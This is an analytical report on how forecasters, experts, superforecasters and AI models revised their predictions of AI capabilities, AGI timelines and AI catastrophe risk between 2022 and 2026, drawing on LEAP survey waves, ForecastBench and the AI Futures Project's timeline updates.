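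Many panelists had also doubted that AI could do the mathematics. They argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career and may need entirely new concepts. Some thought that language models of any size could never produce such concepts. The optimists replied that mathematics has a clear structure and that computers can check the results, and they expected existing models to be enough when combined with tools such as Lean. They also cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that he thought his company and its partners were within about a year and a half of solving a Millennium problem. The optimists were right about mathematics, but the doubters' argument is harder to dismiss in other subjects, where computers can't check the answers.

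Experts disagreed widely even before the proof. A quarter put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, while another quarter put it at 10% or less. For 2040, the top tenth gave at least 95% and the bottom tenth gave 10% or less. Although the median was 20%, a sizeable minority had expected roughly what happened.

The proof also answers the mathematics question from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, though neither side had expected the answer to change its forecasts of catastrophe much.

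### When AI would match the superforecasters

In LEAP's fifth wave, respondents predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. It compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters who made forecasts for it in 2024. The median superforecaster expected this to happen by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

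When the institute announced the results in February 2026, it called superforecasters the most "bullish" group on this question. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, pointing out that many who named an early date also thought an AI win would not mean much. The institute explained these forecasters' reasons in its full report, but mentioned in its announcement only that people debated the significance of the result.

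The superforecasters had three main complaints. AI systems were answering different questions from the ones people had answered in 2024, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. Many questions were about weather, sport or financial data, where fast access to data helps more than judgement. The institute also kept testing new systems, so one might win by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of winning by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

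Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is fair. Predicting when AI will pass a test is different from judging whether the test is a good one. The medians are still valid as forecasts of the date, and they show that the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. However, one superforecaster thought the last stretch would be "brutally hard" for AI because it required good calibration across many odd types of question.

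When Good Judgment wrote its reply, superforecasters still led AI. Good Judgment described them as almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. That figure comes from dividing the AI's error score of 0.59 by the superforecasters' 0.40, which means the superforecasters' error was about a third smaller.

Superforecasters' lead over AI systems disappeared within months. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

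Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that dataset questions and market questions each count for half of ForecastBench's overall score. Dataset questions ask about regularly published figures such as share prices, and AI matched superforecasters on these in May. Market questions are often about one-off events and depend more on judgement. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions too.

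"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "better" or "equal". The comparison of Cassi's system with the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 41% of the time. The other leading entries had p-values of about 0.15. The small number of questions could hide a real difference, and the institute warns that its 2024 human baseline becomes less reliable with age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. AI had therefore become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters about two years before their median date, but had not clearly beaten them overall.

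Contests on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had similar results. Metaculus compared a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters every quarter from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025. The professionals were more accurate all four times, although one margin was small enough to be chance. In the last quarter they led by about 20 points, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy, and the bots showed no sign of catching up.

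By August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. A year earlier, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) withdrew that view, partly because AI had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. An AI can also do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week. But the Cup is an open competition, and de Neufville compares its results to exhibition matches. The Cup results are weaker evidence than the earlier contests against professionals, though much more recent.

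### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared about 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic. The table shows some of the comparisons.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd's own, well above each group's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
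| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | \$90 billion (superforecasters) | \$100 billion by July 2026 |

Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. The superforecasters' error on this question was modest compared with their errors on the benchmarks, although the companies still had five months left to grow. Forecasters also mostly agreed that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, which Todd counts as correct. The panel therefore did worst on how AI would perform on tests, better on how much people would use and pay for it, and best on the wider economy.

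AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a Millennium-type problem. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Like many of the panel's doubters, Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

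The ranking of the groups is less secure than the general finding that forecasts were too slow. Todd chose the comparisons afterwards, and several had end dates still to come, so those could only reveal forecasts that were too low. Company leaders did not answer the same questions as the panel. They made public statements, usually without probabilities, and Todd judges them generously. He says anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well, which allows a leader to be wrong by a factor of three. Still, an error of a year is much smaller than the median expert's four-year error on FrontierMath.

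Todd expected rapid progress, but two of Todd's five formal forecasts on the panel still greatly underestimated AI abilities. The results for the other three fell within the ranges Todd had given. Todd's forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 seemed on track in October, but a forecast of \$225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may prove too high.

### Where superforecasters had become the faster group

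Todd's ranking puts superforecasters behind the experts, but on several LEAP questions they expected faster change.

| Forecast | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% |
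| AI's share of US electricity use, 2030 | 7% | 6% |
| AI's share of US electricity use, 2040 | 12% | 10% |

Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier median year for AGI than experts did. The drug forecast dates from the summer of 2025, so even then superforecasters did not expect slower progress than experts on everything. LEAP described drugs as one of the few subjects in that wave on which superforecasters were meaningfully more optimistic. They expected slightly less growth than experts on electricity, and Todd found that they underestimated revenue growth.

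The panel gave its dates for the software and forecasting questions later, in the 2026 waves. Superforecasters' early dates fit their answers to the repeated question about AI's impact on society, which they raised about twice as much as experts did. But the panel had not answered the software and forecasting questions before, so it is unclear whether superforecasters had changed their minds or would have given early dates in 2025 as well. Some may also have named an early date for a win on ForecastBench because they knew its weaknesses, without thinking the win would mean much.

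On the software question with the nearest deadline, the superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the experts 3.4, so the superforecasters were only slightly closer to the result. Both groups had assumed progress about half as fast as METR measured.

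## Forecasts of AI catastrophe in 2022 and 2026

LEAP ran its ninth wave, on AI risks, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, starting eight days after the panel had raised its forecasts of AI's impact on society. LEAP asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe, as the 2022 tournament had. The median expert said 5% by 2100, less than half the 12% that the tournament's AI experts had given.

### How closely the two questions match

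Both questions use the same death toll, which today would mean over 800 million deaths within five years. They may differ on what counts as AI causing those deaths. Hadshar quotes the tournament's extinction question, which asked whether AI would "cause" extinction, but labels its catastrophe question only as catastrophic risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth wave describes a catastrophe "directly caused by AI".

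The word "directly" could exclude many deaths that AI helps to cause. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports a missile attack, and a government that trusts it starts a nuclear war. Someone who took "directly" strictly would not count those deaths, because people launched the weapons.

Some participants in 2022 counted such cases. One team expected armed forces to bring AI into strategic planning without understanding it well, and thought this made nuclear war more likely over time. Another included the risk from AI well short of AGI in systems such as energy, food supply and finance. If LEAP's panelists read their question more strictly, they would have given lower forecasts than the 2022 participants even if they held the same beliefs. Neither survey measured how large this effect might be.

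### Lower forecasts for 2050 and 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' forecasts without any assumption about AI progress. The table compares them with the 2022 forecasts. Its middle column adjusts the 2022 figures for the time that has passed, assuming the risk was the same every year.

| AI catastrophe by | AI experts, 2022 | The same, adjusted for time passed | LEAP experts, 2026 |
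|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.20% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 5% | 4.4% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12% | 11.5% | 5% |

The passing of time explains very little of the difference for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the new forecast is higher than the adjusted one, but this is weak evidence of growing worry about the next few years. The 2022 experts may have expected most of the risk before 2030 to come in the last year or two, when AI would be most capable. In that case, the passing of time should hardly have lowered their forecast by 2026.

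Almost all of the difference is therefore in the forecasts for after 2030. The 2022 medians rise by 4.65 percentage points between 2030 and 2050 and by another 7 points over the rest of the century. The 2026 medians rise by 1.7 and 3 points over the same periods. LEAP's experts are different people from the 2022 group and come from a wider range of fields, which may account for much of the difference, so the figures do not show that anyone became less worried.

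Experts in the ninth wave also estimated the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. Their medians were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, close to the superforecasters' tournament forecasts of 3.85% and 9.05%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the experts' forecast of 5% by 2100 was still more than twice the 2022 superforecasters' 2.13%.

That last comparison doesn't measure the gap between the two groups in 2026, so whether and how the gap has changed since 2022 is an open question. The institute's summary of the wave gives superforecasters' medians for smaller disasters and government restrictions, but only experts' medians for catastrophe. Using the superforecasters' 2022 figures instead would mean assuming that their forecasts hadn't changed in almost four years. Their forecasts of AI's impact on society had changed about twice as much as the experts' in the previous nine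 months alone.

### Catastrophe after slow or rapid progress

The institute also asked for forecasts that assumed either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is just a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it at least matches the best people. These are the experts' median forecasts.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress | Rapid as a multiple of slow |
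|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

Panelists with high and low forecasts agreed that speed matters because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But the scenarios describe progress only up to 2030. AI could progress slowly until then and still become extremely powerful in the 2040s, and the 2% forecast for 2100 has to include that possibility.

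There are two possible explanations for why a slow start would still cut the risk to a fifth. People might use the extra years to prepare. Or slow progress up to 2030 might be a sign that AI is harder to build than it looked, so that very powerful systems would arrive much later or never. Only the first explanation implies that deliberately slowing AI down would make the world safer, because a deliberate slowdown would not make AI harder to build. The forecasts can't be used to tell these explanations apart, and the institute says only that they "partially" identify the risk that rapid progress adds.

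### Why faster progress should raise the overall forecast

Someone's overall forecast should be the average of their forecasts for each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. If *s*, *m* and *r* are the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and *M* is the risk after moderate progress, the median expert's figures for 2100 would give an overall risk of

*s* × 2% + *m* × *M* + *r* × 10%

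The institute's summary gives no forecast for moderate progress, so this example assumes 4%. The weights are also assumptions. LEAP's first wave included a question about the three scenarios, but the answers were not the panelists' probabilities, as titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
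| Risk in this scenario | 2% | 4% | 10% | |
| Chance of the scenario, at first | 30% | 45% | 25% | 4.9% |
| Chance of the scenario, after surprisingly fast progress | 20% | 40% | 40% | 6.0% |

This person has become more worried without changing their mind about how dangerous any kind of AI would be. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds 0.8 points to their overall risk estimate, and moving ten points from moderate to rapid adds 0.6.

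By this arithmetic, AI's unexpectedly good results in 2026 should have raised forecasts of catastrophe slightly. The results were mostly in software, mathematics and forecasting, while the rapid scenario also requires prize-winning novels and robots that can fix the plumbing in any home. A panelist could reasonably raise their probability of rapid progress by only a few points, which would add a few tenths of a point to their forecast of catastrophe.

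LEAP's experts cannot have given lower forecasts in 2026 only because they expected slower progress. By the same arithmetic, even if LEAP's median expert had been certain of rapid progress, their forecast would have been 10% for 2100, slightly below the 12% from 2022, and 5% for 2050, the same as in 2022. The tournament's AI experts were far from certain that powerful AI would come so soon. The few who answered the question gave a median 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030. LEAP's experts must therefore also have thought that powerful AI would be less dangerous than the tournament's experts did, or have read the question more narrowly.

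This conclusion is approximate because medians do not always combine as one person's forecasts would. A consistent person would give rapid progress the same chance whichever year's figures were used. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the experts' medians would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress from the 2030 figures, 25% from the 2050 figures and 38% from the 2100 figures.

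### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. The institute also divided each respondent's forecast for AI by their forecast for all causes. By this measure, the median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

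These figures imply that the risk from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics, hardly depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is rapid, that risk is 15% minus 10%, or 5 percentage points. If progress is slow, and 2% is about 30% of the total, then the total is nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5 points. Without any assumption about progress, the risk is 10% minus 5%, or 5 points. These estimates are rough because they come from subtracting medians.

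It is also a little surprising, because AI could plausibly change those other risks greatly. For example, it might help people stop a pandemic or start one. Perhaps panelists expected the good and bad effects to cancel out. They may also have counted any catastrophe that AI made more likely as an AI catastrophe, which would leave the other risks unchanged by definition.

The panelists' reasons suggest that they drew this line in different places. Those who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main dangers other than AI were substantial on their own. Two people could therefore agree on how likely an engineered pandemic is and what AI would contribute to it, yet give different forecasts of AI catastrophe. This will matter more as people use AI more, because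 fewer disasters will happen without AI playing some part.

In 2022 the superforecasters' median forecast for the risk of catastrophe from any cause was 9.05%, and their median for AI catastrophe was 2.13%, or about a quarter of that. AI made up a larger share of their extinction risk, at 0.38% out of 1%.

### Frequent harm and rare catastrophe

Respondents in the ninth wave also estimated the chance of a far smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or \$100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters had been much less worried than AI experts about catastrophe in 2022, but they gave this smaller disaster a slightly higher probability than LEAP's experts did.

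Assuming such an event happens by 2050, both groups gave it a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Without that assumption, the median expert's forecasts imply about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035, while the superforecasters' forecasts imply 18% and 35%.

The threshold of 50 deaths is far lower than the alternative of \$100 billion in damage. In its later forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to \$220 billion in damage, or \$2.2 million per death. At that rate, \$100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths, 900 times the death threshold, which a single airliner crash could meet. Most of the routes to harm that forecasters considered do not require an AI with goals of its own. They most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous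 or AI-assisted weapons. Transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon ranked lower.

An AI catastrophe would kill at least 16 million times as many people as the minimum for the smaller disaster, yet the median expert thought it only about 30 times less likely by 2050. If catastrophes were just very large accidents, these forecasts would imply that the probability falls by only about 40% each time the death toll rises tenfold. Panelists who gave catastrophe a few per cent probably had a different kind of event in mind, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, which would kill far more people than an accident.

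The main reason panelists gave for expecting harm without catastrophe was that the harm would serve as a warning. Some expected early disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The sceptics in the 2023 study had also relied on this argument. Teams in the 2022 tournament had given other reasons. One said AI could help defenders as well as attackers: AI that helps design a pathogen could also help find a vaccine, though producing the vaccine would take time, and armed forces were already developing weapons against small drones. Another argued that an AI that took an interest in human affairs would be more likely to control people than to destroy them, because people could be useful to it.

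The warning argument works if AI's failures grow gradually, so that a disaster that kills hundreds comes years before one that could kill millions. It is much weaker if AI improves suddenly. Some of the 2022 teams thought that an AI able to do its own research might improve too quickly for people to keep control, and that several such systems could fight over resources and kill people as a by-product. It is also unclear how a forecaster should react to an early disaster, which would be evidence both that AI is dangerous and that people will then take the danger seriously.

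### Whether governments would act in time

Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 safety concerns would lead the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union to restrict the first public release of an AI model. The experts' median forecasts were 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Their forecasts also imply only about a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031, so they seem to have expected at least one government to act before the first such event.

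Those who expected early action took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level. They also pointed to enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Others replied that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product instead of stopping its release.

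Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not meet the question's conditions because Anthropic had already released the models. It still supports the view that governments can act quickly, though an order aimed only at foreign nationals would do little to prevent an accident in the United States.

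One restriction on a release also provides far less protection than the warning argument requires. A government could satisfy the question by delaying one model by a month, but to prevent a catastrophe, governments might have to restrict the most dangerous systems everywhere for many years.

### Cybercrime and democracy

Two other sets of questions in the ninth wave were about harms that would not count as catastrophes. The first was about the losses from cybercrime that people report to the FBI, which rose from \$10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly \$21 billion in 2025. The experts' medians were:

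| Reported losses in | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | \$25 billion | \$31 billion |
| 2028 | \$35 billion | \$50 billion |
| 2031 | \$46 billion | \$70 billion |

Experts thus expected rapid progress to raise these losses by about half in 2031, a much smaller proportional effect than the fivefold increase in the risk of catastrophe by 2050. One explanation is that much cybercrime needs no better AI than criminals already have. Respondents expected faked audio and video, automated targeting and personalised messages to increase fraud, and those with high forecasts thought that attackers would benefit more than defenders. Researchers will be able to check these forecasts within a few years, unlike those of catastrophe by 2100. The losses would show whether experts had correctly judged how far AI helps attackers, though high losses would not show that the forecasts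 of catastrophe were right.

The second set was about the world's ten largest economies. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two more would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three more would. Forecasters who gave higher probabilities argued that AI would make surveillance, censorship and repression more effective. A person could therefore think AI catastrophe very unlikely and still expect rapid progress to do lasting political damage.

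### No new forecasts of extinction

The institute does not appear to have asked both groups again since 2022 for the chance that AI causes human extinction. For the 2023 study, it chose participants because they disagreed and asked them about existential catastrophe, which includes an unrecoverable collapse. In LEAP's ninth wave, it asked about the death of a tenth of humanity.

This leaves out extinction, the question on which the groups had differed most as a ratio (about 8 to 1 by 2100). The newer forecasts of catastrophe are a poor substitute, because people disagree about how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. The tournament's AI experts gave median forecasts of 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, so extinction was a quarter as likely. The five AI experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave 0.24% and 3%, according to Hadshar, which makes extinction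 about a twelfth as likely. Applying these proportions to LEAP's 5% forecast of catastrophe would give an extinction forecast of 1.25% or 0.4%, and nobody knows which is closer to what LEAP's experts believe.

Forecasters could also have lowered their forecasts of catastrophe without changing their forecasts of extinction. For example, someone might have become less worried about an AI-assisted pandemic that kills one person in ten, but no less worried about an AI that takes control of the world and kills everyone.

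### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began to put similar questions to AI models. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that updates the models' forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, then gives its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The dashboard takes the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

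| Forecast | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI models, 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

Most of the difference between the experts' and the models' forecasts comes from AI. For 2100, the models' forecast is 7.3 percentage points higher than the experts' for AI and 1.7 points higher for the remaining causes. The models' AI forecasts are much closer to those of the tournament's AI experts, who gave 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100.

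This resemblance does not mean that the 2022 experts were right, because the models may partly be repeating what people have said. They learned from human writing and can search the web, where the 2022 results have been available for years. The questions also differ slightly, since the models forecast catastrophes in which AI is the "proximate cause", and the institute calls the LEAP question only similar.

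A median of four forecasts also depends heavily on which models are included. For 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two must both have been at least 4.5%. Opus 5's forecast agreed with that of LEAP's experts, and the other three were well above it. All four models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

A much larger group of models gave similar answers to a different question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models, which averaged 10.2%. The middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. Loss of control over AI was given as the main cause in 88% of answers. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones, but their estimates were no higher. The models learned from much of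 the same text, so their answers are not independent, and their agreement may only reflect what that text contains.

The best argument for taking the models seriously is that some AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as accurately as superforecasters. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers now need to find out how much this skill declines on less ordinary questions, including conditional ones. The institute's dashboard relies on both long-range and conditional forecasts. For example, each model estimates how the risk would change if AI's abilities in March 2027 were at the 75th percentile of what that model expects. Under that condition, the models' forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 were 1.42 times as high, which would take the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%. LEAP's experts also forecast more risk if progress is faster.

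Human panelists tire of answering the same questions and drop out, but the institute can ask a model every week. It can also keep running an old model beside its replacement to see whether news or the change of model moved the forecast. The dashboard also covers a risk that LEAP's catastrophe question leaves out, in which people lose control of their future to AI but fewer than a tenth of them die.

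## How other surveys and forecasting groups revised their dates

So far, the evidence that forecasters changed their minds has come almost entirely from one institute's studies. Other groups have also published forecasts more than once, and most now expect powerful AI much sooner than they did in 2022. Some switched to later dates during 2025 and then moved them earlier again. Few published new estimates of the danger along with their new dates.

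### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

The research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and received 738 replies in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It asked them when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked separately when machines could do the same for every occupation.

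| AI researchers' forecast | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which automating every occupation has a 50% chance | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 5% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, and the researchers' dates for specific tasks also moved earlier. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python programs by about 2027, and in 2023 by about 2025, although AI could arguably already do so in 2023, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. AI Impacts surveyed researchers from two conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals in 2023, so the 13-year shift does not show how many individuals changed their minds.

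The answers also depended heavily on the question, with differences much larger than the 13-year shift. The researchers put the dates when machines could beat people at every task and when they could do every occupation 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a set of tasks and the two dates should be about the same. They gave high-level machine intelligence a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s, but gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Their dates also changed a lot depending on whether they were given a year and asked for a probability or the reverse, as the AI Futures Project noted in *AI Futures Model* (2025).

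The researchers moved their dates earlier, but their median estimate of extinction risk stayed the same. These answers can be consistent because the extinction question had no deadline. Someone who thinks the outcome depends on what kind of AI people build, not when they build it, would expect the same danger 13 years sooner. LEAP's panelists, however, mostly thought that faster progress was more dangerous. The researchers also disagreed widely about the risk, which the median doesn't show. In 2022, 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

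### Samotsvety's higher forecasts

Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with very strong records on public forecasting sites, and a few of its members are superforecasters. In 2022, 11 members gave forecasts much higher than those of the superforecasters in that year's tournament. The table gives separate figures for the five who had not been closely involved in effective altruism before they joined Samotsvety.

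| Samotsvety's forecast, 2022 | All 11 | The five |
|---|---|---|
| AI with goals people did not intend takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, assuming AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% |

Eli Lifland, one of the group's founders, ran the survey. For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which gives low forecasts more influence than an ordinary average. Forecasts of 5% and 50%, for example, combine to about 19% instead of 27.5%. Forecasts of a takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so the 25% figure was far from a consensus.

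The tournament's follow-up survey used almost the same definition of AGI, based on cheap AI replacing human labour. Its superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, while Samotsvety gave it 32% by about 2042. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1%, compared with Samotsvety's 38% for existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, but even if extinction made up only a fifth of Samotsvety's risk, roughly the proportion Ryan Greenblatt suggested, it would still be almost 8%.

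A good forecasting record therefore doesn't lead everyone to a low estimate of AI risk. Most of Samotsvety's members had read or skimmed a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weeks. The report may have persuaded them, or people who already found such arguments plausible may have been more likely to join, since some members came through social connections. The five members with fewer ties to effective altruism gave lower estimates of the danger but a slightly higher chance of AGI by 2100, so the members seem to have disagreed more about what AGI would do than about whether it would come.

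### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for AGI

Lifland later worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, at the AI Futures Project. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Both forecasters have kept a record of the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. They now define AGI as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but some of their early figures come from looser statements.

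| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

By November 2026, everyone who wrote the AI 2027 scenario had a median date between September 2027 and September 2028, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). Kokotajlo and Lifland had been 31 years apart at the end of 2021 and were now at most one year apart, almost entirely because Lifland had changed his date. Kokotajlo had made his big change earlier, moving his date from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by November 2020, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

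In 2021 Lifland discounted early dates, reasoning that people who go into AI safety are more likely than others to expect AI soon. In July 2022 Lifland moved the forecast ten years earlier because of AI's scores on the MATH and MMLU tests. Later changes followed GPT-4, unexpectedly high scores on RE-Bench and early results from the group's own forecasting model. Lifland attributes part of the change in mid-2024 to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. That can be a sensible way to learn, but it means the two forecasters' agreement is not independent evidence for an early date.

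### Why the dates moved later in 2025

Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap that would remain between an AI that had mastered the benchmarks and a superhuman programmer. In July, Lifland moved his own forecast from 2031 to 2033 after correcting the forecasting model, partly in response to an outside critic, and after seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down.

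The group then rebuilt the model. Both versions started from METR's time horizons and estimated when AI would be able to do all of a leading company's coding. Both also accounted for AI speeding up its own development. In the old version, the group had assumed a large speed-up well before AI could do all the coding, but in the new one it assumed a much smaller one. With typical settings, the predicted date moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. The AI Futures Project said these changes to the model had moved its views more than any new evidence about AI had.

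Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model, although the result clashed with his strong intuition that full automation of coding was less than five years away. Lifland thought 2032 was about right and gave a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085.

Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the year the authors had once thought most likely with a new median. The most likely single year usually comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, so part of the reported delay came from switching measures. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

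### Why they moved earlier in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main reasons. New models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the faster trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for full automation from three years of work to one.

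In a simple calculation, going from 1.5 hours, the record that April, to three working years of 2,000 hours each takes 12 doublings, or about 66 months at the old rate. Lowering the target to one year saves nine months, and the faster doubling saves another 16. Kokotajlo's date moved by less than these 25 months because the full model does not assume a constant doubling time. The nine months, more than a third of the saving in this example, come from a judgement about how capable AI needs to be, which no measurement had settled.

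In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted. In the scenario, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after the scenario's publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of the pace, these become 32 and 51 months, which puts the jump between late 2027 and mid-2029. With more data, they raised the estimate to 75% in July.

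One critic objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The amount AI was speeding up research, which matters most to the scenario, was only 17% of the predicted level by the authors' estimate. One author replied that AI companies' revenue, a better sign of real-world usefulness, had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

By August the group was relying mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2 and expected the amount above 1 to double every five months. Full automation would correspond to an uplift of about 20, so the amount above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in spring 2028. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff implied much faster growth in uplift, from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but Kokotajlo thought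 employees probably overestimated the effect.

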